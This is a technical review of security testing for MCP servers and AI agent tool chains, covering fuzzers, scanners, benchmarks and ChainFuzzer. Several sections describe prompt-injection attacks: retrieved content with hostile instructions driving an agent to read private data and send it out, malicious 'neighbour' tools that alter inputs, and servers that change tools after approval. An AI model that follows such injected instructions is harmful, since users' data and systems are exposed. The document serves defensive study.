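For *Exposed by Design*, independent researcher Nicolás Padilla searched 11 sources in July 2026, including package registries and certificate records, and confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet. Padilla then tested 414 of them with a program called Corvus, which doesn't need the servers' source code. Of its 34 modules, 13 only examine a server's descriptions and schemas, and the other 21 interact with the server.

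A typical module sends a prepared input and compares the reply with the reply to an ordinary request. A much longer reply, a delay or a revealing error message counts as a signal. Corvus gives each signal a confidence score, and Padilla reviewed the high-scoring ones by hand. *Exposed by Design* does not describe using one reply to improve the next input, so Corvus runs a checklist of tests rather than a guided search.

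Padilla reported 68 flaws to the developers, and 19 of them are public. The three described in detail are an SQL injection in a document search, a tool that would contact an internal cloud address, and a tool that copied the caller's text into a model's instructions. Each takes only one hostile call to trigger. The ordinary request sent for comparison only helps detect the flaw.

The evidence for the second of these flaws is inconclusive. A request for the internal address took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for an address that leads nowhere, and Padilla concludes that the server could reach the internal service. The delay suggests that the tool tried to connect when it should have refused, but the attempt could have timed out without reaching the service.

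The most prominent result, that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, also needs care, because OAuth is one standard for controlling access and servers without it may use keys or tokens instead. The paper sometimes describes all these servers as unauthenticated. In the one scan that recorded which servers offered tools without requiring credentials, 106 of 464 (23%) did.

Padilla's rules of conduct excluded most tests of call order. Corvus was not supposed to modify a server's state, which is sensible for servers that belong to someone else. But a tester can't check whether a deleted note still appears in a search without creating and deleting a note. Scans of live servers are therefore likely to miss most sequence-dependent bugs, however many servers they cover. Also, 41.6% of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on July 21 were gone three days later, so a server might disappear before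 anyone can confirm a bug that takes careful work to reproduce.

One Corvus module does compare the server at two moments. It requests the list of tools twice, with a pause or a tool call in between, and reports any unannounced change. The check is meant to catch "rug pulls", in which a server presents harmless tools and changes them after the user has approved them.

It isn't clear whether the check ever found one. Padilla reports its results under "tool poisoning", which affected 47 servers, but that category also includes suspicious wording in a single list, and the paper gives no separate count. The check is also easy to evade. Calling another tool won't reveal a change that only `connect_database` triggers, and a 30-second pause won't expose a server that waits a week. MCPLint, an open-source testing program, can compare lists over longer periods because it saves a fingerprint of the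 tool definitions and checks later versions against it.

A change isn't necessarily an attack, either. Padilla's last scan took place four days before the protocol version that stopped tool lists from varying by connection, so the only fault in some unannounced changes may have been a missing notification.

### What "coverage" means without the server's code

MCPLint is also advertised as offering "coverage-guided fuzzing". Its documentation doesn't define coverage or describe a way to instrument the server (add code that records which parts of the program run). A fuzzer that connects to an uninstrumented server as an ordinary client receives only the replies, so it can't determine which branches a call executed.

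*Fuzzer Design* explains that MCP Server Fuzzer, another open-source program, avoids instrumentation so that it also works on remote servers. The program reduces each reply to a signature based on the type of error, any protocol violations and the shape of the response. It stores inputs that produce interesting signatures and mutates them later. The developers list tracking of executed code as a future feature.

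The `check` function from the first section returns the same thing for `good` and `bood`, although `bood` gets further into the code. A fuzzer guided only by replies therefore has no basis for keeping `bood`, and has to guess both letters at once.

Replies are still useful when they contain a lot of information, as AFLNet's response codes sometimes did. If `search_notes` returns a new kind of error when the two dates are in the wrong order, the fuzzer can keep that input and build on it. But reply signatures would not help find the bug where a deleted note still appears in a search, because the faulty result has the same shape as a correct one.

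MCP Server Fuzzer tests each tool separately, with ten calls per tool by default. It can also send batches of two to five protocol messages to test how a server handles mixed messages, but it doesn't pass one tool's result to another. Up to five calls may run at the same time, which could accidentally expose a bug that depends on overlapping calls. Such a bug would be hard to reproduce because the order of calls isn't fixed.

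MCP Server Fuzzer treats every exception as a bug, even when a server has correctly rejected invalid input. Its *MCP Server Fuzz Results & Fuzzer Testing Guide* covers three servers, mostly with five calls per tool. On a server that controls the Chrome browser, 13 of 130 calls raised exceptions, and the report lists the seven tools involved under "vulnerabilities found". The same page cites several of those tools as good examples of rejecting invalid input. For instance, `take_screenshot` had correctly refused an unknown image format. On a chart-drawing server, 49 of 50 calls raised exceptions. Most of the listed causes are wrong data types, missing fields or empty data, although a few calls ran for more than a minute and may point to real problems.

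The apparent successes are just as doubtful. The Chrome server's `performance_stop_trace` tool, which stops a performance recording started by another tool, scored 100%. Its five calls had nothing to stop unless a recording was already running. Another server scored 100% on tools for reading a process's output and stopping a search, but those calls may well have only reported that no such process or search existed. A tester would have to start a recording, process or search first to learn whether these tools work.

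### Rules that span several calls

One open-source program, mcp-wallfacer, does test the order of calls. Two of its 17 rule sets cover several steps. One creates a record, deletes it and tries to read it. The other logs out and checks that the old login token no longer works. A separate mode sends overlapping calls and looks for data leaking between sessions.

The tester uses a few lines in a settings file to tell mcp-wallfacer which of the server's tools create, read and delete records. These lines supply the links between tools that RESTler's method would need. The tester may also have to permit the deletion, because by default mcp-wallfacer does not call tools that look destructive.

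These rules resemble the ones that Atlidakis and colleagues used on web services, except that here people also choose the call sequences in advance. The standard rule would catch a notes server whose `read_note` returns a deleted note. If the deleted note's text stayed in the search index, the standard rule would miss it, and somebody would have to write another rule that ends with a search.

There is little evidence of how many bugs such rules find in practice. The documentation includes a demonstration server with seven planted bugs, but a list of findings from real servers is still on the developers' to-do list. The to-do list also mentions a coverage report, but it would measure which tools and rule sets a test has used, so a test could reach full coverage without executing most of the server's code.

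### Scanners that flag almost everything

Many developers and companies rely on scanners instead of fuzzers because a scanner is quick and often doesn't need to call any tools. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable these scanners are. They first built MCPZoo, a collection of 64,611 different MCP servers. AI agents installed the servers and diagnosed and repaired failures, and more than 37,288 servers can now be run for testing. An earlier release, described in *MCPZoo* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), had just over ten thousand working servers.

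The scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky. Chen and colleagues distrust this figure because fewer than half of the alerts in a manually checked sample were correct, and different scanners gave inconsistent results. Even if the figure were accurate, a warning that applies to almost every server wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

Half or more of the flagged servers could still have a problem, because a server can have several alerts. If a server has three, and each is independently correct half the time, the chance that at least one is correct is seven in eight. The study is strong evidence that individual alerts are unreliable but weaker evidence about how many servers are safe.

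Smaller studies also found many false alarms. AppSec Santa's *MCP Server Security Audit 2026* examined 33 servers and judged only six of 27 alerts to be genuine concerns. Most of the others had flagged normal instructions in tool descriptions or things the tools were designed to do.

Having a language model read the code doesn't automatically solve the problem. In the review mentioned in the previous section, Oliveira and Fiser had one AI agent report possible flaws and a second remove obvious errors. They then gave a random sample of 2,287 remaining reports to an agent based on a different model, which accepted 438. The two models therefore disagreed on roughly four out of five reports.

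Scanners also miss a lot. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two scanners on 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. One scanner, mcp-scan, flagged only four servers, all of which had hostile instructions in their tool descriptions. Detecting a malicious server is a different task from finding an accidental flaw, but both can require knowing what the code does.

Scanners can check combinations of tools without calling them. Invariant Labs designed mcp-scan to look for "toxic flows", where tools that are harmless separately could together leak private data. Such a warning is useful for deciding which tools to give one agent, but it can't show that a particular order of calls makes a server misbehave, because that depends on what the server stores between calls.

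MCPZoo may prove more useful than the scanner results. Its tens of thousands of working servers remove much of the installation problem that shrank ToFu's sample. Researchers can also create and delete data on their own copies, which Padilla couldn't do on other people's live servers.

### Benchmarks that score the agent

Red-teaming benchmarks test whether an agent falls for an attack. One of the larger ones, MCP Security Bench (MSB), has 2,000 attack instances and 405 tools. It connects an agent to working tools, some of them malicious, and gives the agent a task. It records a finding when the agent does what the attacker wanted, whether or not any server has a bug.

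Some of MSB's cases span several calls. In a tool-transfer attack, one tool directs the agent to a second tool, which does the harm. In a retrieval attack, the agent fetches a document containing hostile instructions, then makes another call to carry them out. Testing the agent's response to each tool separately would miss both attacks.

Order matters in these cases because of what the agent has already read, even if the servers have stored nothing. The harmful second call would usually do the same damage on a fresh copy of its server. These attacks are therefore tool chains, and they provide no evidence about how often tool servers have sequence-dependent bugs.

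## ChainFuzzer: testing chains of tools through an agent

The most direct published claim that combinations of tools matter comes from ChainFuzzer, a system from March 2026. It gets AI agents to use several tools in sequence and checks whether hostile data reaches a dangerous operation. ChainFuzzer found 365 vulnerabilities in 20 agent applications, and its developers report that 302 of them (83%) need more than one tool. They conclude that testing one tool at a time would miss most of the risk.

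That may be right for agents, but the result is much weaker evidence about tool servers. ChainFuzzer tested the tools that come with agent applications such as AutoGPT and Langflow, not separate MCP servers. More importantly, the 302 may include many chains whose last tool would do the same damage if called directly.

### Working backward from a sink

In one of the paper's examples, an agent searches the web, downloads something it found, writes the content to a file and runs the file. Each tool is ordinary, but together they could let a stranger who wrote a web page run code on the agent's computer.

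ChainFuzzer starts from the end of such a chain. It searches the source code of every tool for five kinds of sink: functions that run system commands, run program code, contact web addresses, query databases or fill in templates. It keeps a tool only if the tool's inputs can affect what reaches the sink, so it ignores a tool that always runs the same command. This left 199 "sink tools" out of 998. The five kinds don't include opening files, so ChainFuzzer doesn't look for path traversal, the most common serious bug in ToFu's results.

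From each sink tool, ChainFuzzer works backward to the tools that could supply it with data. It uses two rules:

- **Direct link.** One tool returns a value that another accepts, such as a search that returns a `url` and a download tool that takes one.
- **Indirect link.** One tool saves something to a file or database, and another later reads or runs it.

The indirect rule doesn't require an identifier to pass between the tools, so it covers connections that RESTler's method would miss. ChainFuzzer finds these connections by analyzing the code, while HEALER finds similar ones by running calls.

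Both rules link too many tools, since almost any tool that returns text could feed any tool that accepts text. A language model therefore discards chains that make no sense as a task, such as summarising a document and then creating a database index. This leaves 2,388 candidate chains.

ChainFuzzer's developers checked 200 of the extracted chains by hand, ten from each application, and found every link correct in 183. The 200 chains had 740 links, so they average nearly five tools each if every chain is a simple line. The check shows that most of the extracted chains are real, but it doesn't measure how many real chains ChainFuzzer missed.

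ChainFuzzer narrowed the search to about 119 chains per application. Each application has about 50 tools, which allows more than 300 million ordered series of five tools, even before choosing arguments.

### Getting an agent to carry out the chain

ChainFuzzer calls tools through an agent, which runs on GPT-5.1. It writes a request that asks the agent to carry out the steps in order. Agents often skip a step, choose a different tool or try to use a file that doesn't exist yet. ChainFuzzer records a trace of each run, including the tools called, their arguments and their results. A language model compares the trace with the intended chain and rewrites the part of the request that went wrong. ChainFuzzer accepts the request once the agent has completed the whole chain five times in a row.

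This worked for 2,213 of the 2,388 chains. On the 200 sampled chains, agents completed the intended steps in 27% of runs with the original requests and 95% with the corrected ones. A tester who used only the original requests would have missed many chains that an agent can carry out. But the corrected requests spell out the steps, so these figures don't show how often an agent would follow the same chain during ordinary work.

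ChainFuzzer then places a hostile value where outside data first enters the chain, either in the user's message or in content that a tool retrieves. It reports a vulnerability if the value reaches the sink and, for most kinds of sink, has an observable effect there. It also had to deal with the model refusing some of the requests.

The developers call this grey-box fuzzing, but ChainFuzzer gets its feedback from the traces, not from code coverage. The traces show that the agent called the download tool and got an error, but not whether one input got further into the tool's code than another.

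Testing through an agent is also slow. The whole study made 236,000 tool calls in 68 hours, or about one per second, compared with ToFu's median of 43 per second.

### Where the hostile data came from

ChainFuzzer confirmed vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications.

| Kind of sink | Hostile user | Hostile outside content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running commands | 82 | 39 | 121 |
| Contacting web addresses | 44 | 53 | 97 |
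| Running program code | 53 | 26 | 79 |
| Querying databases | 29 | 16 | 45 |
| Filling in templates | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| Total | 225 | 140 | 365 |

A hostile user here is someone talking to an agent that runs on another person's or company's computer. This threat is realistic because a customer chatting with a company's agent shouldn't be able to run commands on the company's machines.

The table doesn't separate single-tool from multi-tool vulnerabilities. But only 140 of the 365 vulnerabilities started with outside content, so at least 162 of the 302 multi-tool ones started with a hostile user. Such a user might not need the chain if the agent would call the last tool on request.

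### What the 302 counts

The ChainFuzzer paper describes the 365 vulnerabilities as unique, but there are only 199 sink tools, so at least 166 of the vulnerabilities must end in a tool already counted for another one. Some tools may have more than one flaw, or the same flaw may be counted several times because an agent can reach it by several routes.

Suppose `run_script` runs any script it receives, and an agent can pass it text from a web search, an email or a database. Counting each route separately would give three vulnerabilities, although the developer would have only one tool to fix. The published results don't give the number of distinct faulty tools, so readers can't properly compare them with ToFu's 253 bugs, which exclude duplicates.

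Chains also had many more chances to produce a finding, because there were 12 times as many chains as sink tools. The 302 multi-tool vulnerabilities amount to about one for every eight chains, and the 63 single-tool ones to about one for every three sink tools. These rates are rough, since one chain or tool can produce several findings, but they suggest that testing a single tool was more likely to find a vulnerability than testing a chain.

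The comparison with single-tool testing is also limited. When the developers switched off ChainFuzzer's chain extraction, they found 63 vulnerabilities, the same number that the full version had classified as single-tool. This ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what it contributes, shows that ChainFuzzer needs chain extraction to find the other 302. But a tester designed for single calls might find more than 63, because it could send arguments of its choice straight to a tool, while the reduced version still had to work through an agent.

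### Would one direct call have been enough?

The most useful missing experiment is the test from the first section, which sends the last call, with exactly the same arguments, to a fresh copy of the software. The likely result depends on how the last tool gets its data:

| Link to the last tool | Argument of the last call | Result on a fresh copy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: a search returns an address, and the download tool contacts it | The hostile address | The tool contacts the address again |
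| Indirect: one tool writes a file, and another runs it | An ordinary file name | The call fails because the file doesn't exist |

In the direct case, the earlier tools only deliver the hostile value, so a single call exposes the same weakness. ChainFuzzer's rule for choosing sink tools supports this, because it selects tools whose inputs can affect the sink. In the indirect case, the file left by an earlier call is part of the cause, so the vulnerability depends on the sequence. But a tester who put a hostile file in place first would need only one call, as with most of the GitLab bugs that RESTler found.

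The published results don't divide the 302 bugs between direct and indirect links, so the number that depend on a sequence of tool calls could be anywhere from a few to a large majority.

### Tools that are supposed to run code

Of the 365 vulnerabilities, 200 involve running commands or program code. Many agents have a tool whose purpose is to run one or the other, and ChainFuzzer's rules contain no exception for such tools. For commands, the oracle requires only that a value the attacker can influence reaches the function that runs them, so a terminal tool can meet this condition when it is working as intended.

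ToFu and VIPER-MCP don't count tools that simply work as intended, and Ananto and colleagues write that runtime fuzzing doesn't target mere "capability". ChainFuzzer's developers recommend replacing free-form commands with fixed templates, which suggests that at least some of their sink tools accepted any command. They don't report how many did, but applying ToFu's rule could reduce the 302 considerably.

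### The case for treating the chain as the flaw

ChainFuzzer treats the chain itself as the flaw, because hostile data can reach a dangerous operation only when an agent combines the tools. In the four-step example, the search tool and the tool that runs files both work correctly, but the chain runs a stranger's text as a program. The last call may contain only a file name, which looks the same whether the user or a stranger wrote the file.

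This is a good argument, and excluding code-running tools doesn't defeat it. If a tool may legitimately run any script, the script's origin distinguishes an attack from normal use, and a test of the tool alone can't account for that origin. The exclusion makes sense for counting bugs in tools, but an application that connects a web search to a terminal still has a security problem.

The developers propose three defences, which fit different views of where the fault lies:

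- **Restrict the last tool.** It could fill checked arguments into a fixed command, or contact only approved web addresses. One such fix can block every chain that ends in that tool.
- **Label data that passes between tools.** A file or record would carry information about which tool produced it and whether its content came from the user or from outside. Later tools would accept only the kinds of data they declare.
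- **Check origins before a sink.** The application would refuse to use outside text as a database query or a template.

The first would be enough if the last tool were always at fault. The other two are useful when the tool must stay flexible. They would also make new sequence-dependent bugs possible. For example, a server might lose a note's label when it saves the note and reads it back.

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) uses the 302 vulnerabilities to argue for controls on agents. It cites them as evidence that using several tools is a frequent cause of vulnerabilities, and points out that ordinary authorization checks judge one call at a time. That criticism holds even if most of the 302 turn out to be single-call bugs, but the paper's claim that multi-tool vulnerabilities are almost five times as common depends on how ChainFuzzer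 counts them.

### Malicious neighbours and useful strangers

Two earlier studies measured how easily data passes between an agent's tools when someone wants to misuse it. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) assumes that one of the tools is malicious. This tool is described as a way to prepare or check the input of a popular tool, so the agent calls it just before or after the popular tool.

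For example, a YouTube search tool in the agent framework LangChain expects a comma-separated list containing the search terms and the number of results. A malicious tool presented as a way to build this list could see and change each search. The search tool then worked correctly on the altered terms, so fuzzing it would not have revealed the attack. But its awkward input format made the malicious tool's stated purpose more plausible, so a simpler format might have prevented this attack.

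Li and colleagues built a scanner called Chord that creates a malicious neighbour for each tool and runs an agent with both. They tested 66 tools from the LangChain and LlamaIndex frameworks. For 75% of the tools, the agent also called the malicious neighbour. The neighbour could collect data from 72% of that group and alter data in 68%, so each attack worked for about half of the 66 tools. These percentages describe how agents choose and connect tools, and don't imply that half the tools contain faulty code.

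*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), first titled *Mind Your Server*, describes an attack that needs no malicious tool. An agent uses one tool to retrieve outside content that contains hostile instructions, a second to read private data and a third to send the data away. The researchers examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers to count how many could perform each step.

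| Part in the chain | Tools |
|---|---|
| Retrieve outside content | 487 |
| Read private data | 406 |
| Send data out | 190 |
| At least one of these | 1,062 |

The 1,062 tools are 8.7% of the total and belong to 370 servers (27%). The true number is probably higher, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts that the team couldn't easily get. Only two servers offered all three parts, so testing servers one at a time would hardly ever reveal a complete chain.

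Multiplying the sizes of the three groups gives about 37 million possible chains, so the same survey could support a report of 1,062 risky tools or of tens of millions of risky combinations. ChainFuzzer's count of 302 has the same problem to a lesser degree, which is a good reason to ask how many different tools are involved in any count of chains.

Zhao and colleagues tried each of ten chains ten times in the code editor Cursor, with tool calls approved automatically. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a tool for work plans and a tool for naming folders in a music collection. The researchers suggest that the agent was unlikely to combine tools with so little in common. ChainFuzzer's language model discards implausible chains for much the same reason.

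Results varied widely by model. In a separate experiment with one popular chain, the attack failed in all 75 attempts against GPT-5 and all 75 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but succeeded in 53 of 75 against Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three are 2025 models, so these rates are a poor guide to agents in late 2026.

Zhao and colleagues explicitly assume that every server is secure by itself. These chains, like the attacks in MCP Security Bench, are therefore not evidence that a server mishandles a sequence of calls.

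### What the agent framework changes

Data also passes through the agent framework on its way from one tool to the next. Patodiya (2026), in *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, sent 18 prepared tool results through four Python frameworks and checked whether the required information arrived in the expected form. The 13 mismatches involved structured values, error flags, and content such as images and linked files. Google's framework passed all the main checks.

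The checks were strict and counted a value as a mismatch if it arrived as text instead of in its own field, although a model could often still read it. Patodiya chose the cases by hand, so the 13 mismatches don't show how often this happens in practice. But they are a reason to be cautious about results from a single framework. If one framework drops an identifier or an error flag that another preserves, a chain could work in one application and fail in the other, even with the same tools and model.

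### Testers that send sequences straight to servers

To learn how a server handles earlier calls, a tester can send the calls directly, avoiding both the model and the framework. No published testing program seems to do this for MCP servers while using code coverage to decide which sequences to keep, though several come close.

The nearest tool is probably mcp-statecheck, an open-source program that generates sequences of protocol messages. According to Patodiya, who read the documentation but didn't run the program, it compares the recorded messages, shortens sequences and can replay them. Patodiya doesn't mention it using code coverage.

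The program uses a differential oracle, which looks for differences between implementations that should behave alike. This suits the protocol's development kits, since they all follow one specification. It is less useful for a notes server, which usually has no second implementation to compare it with. A tester could compare two versions of the same server, but this would miss any bug they share, such as leaving deleted notes in the search index.

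*AgentRFC* (2026) gets its sequences from a formal model of the protocol. A model checker systematically explores the model's possible states, searching for a series of steps that breaks a security rule. The system then turns those steps into real requests, such as connecting, listing tools, calling one and shutting down, and checks whether the running software breaks the same rule. The 42 live tests covered MCP and a protocol for communication between agents.

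This approach has a clear advantage over random sequences because each test comes with a rule that its result might violate. But the model describes only the protocol, not what a particular server's tools do. To detect that the deleted note is still in the search index, somebody would also have to model creating, deleting and searching notes.

SGVEF-LOOP, also from 2026, does use a form of coverage to guide its exploration, but Patodiya describes it as a way to evaluate how agents that use MCP behave. That makes it closer to red-teaming than to server fuzzing.

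MCPLint, which advertises coverage-guided fuzzing without defining coverage, has 56 validation rules, three of which concern the order of protocol requests. The rules run under a separate command from the fuzzer. MCPLint's documentation doesn't describe fuzzing with sequences of tool calls or mention any bugs found that way.
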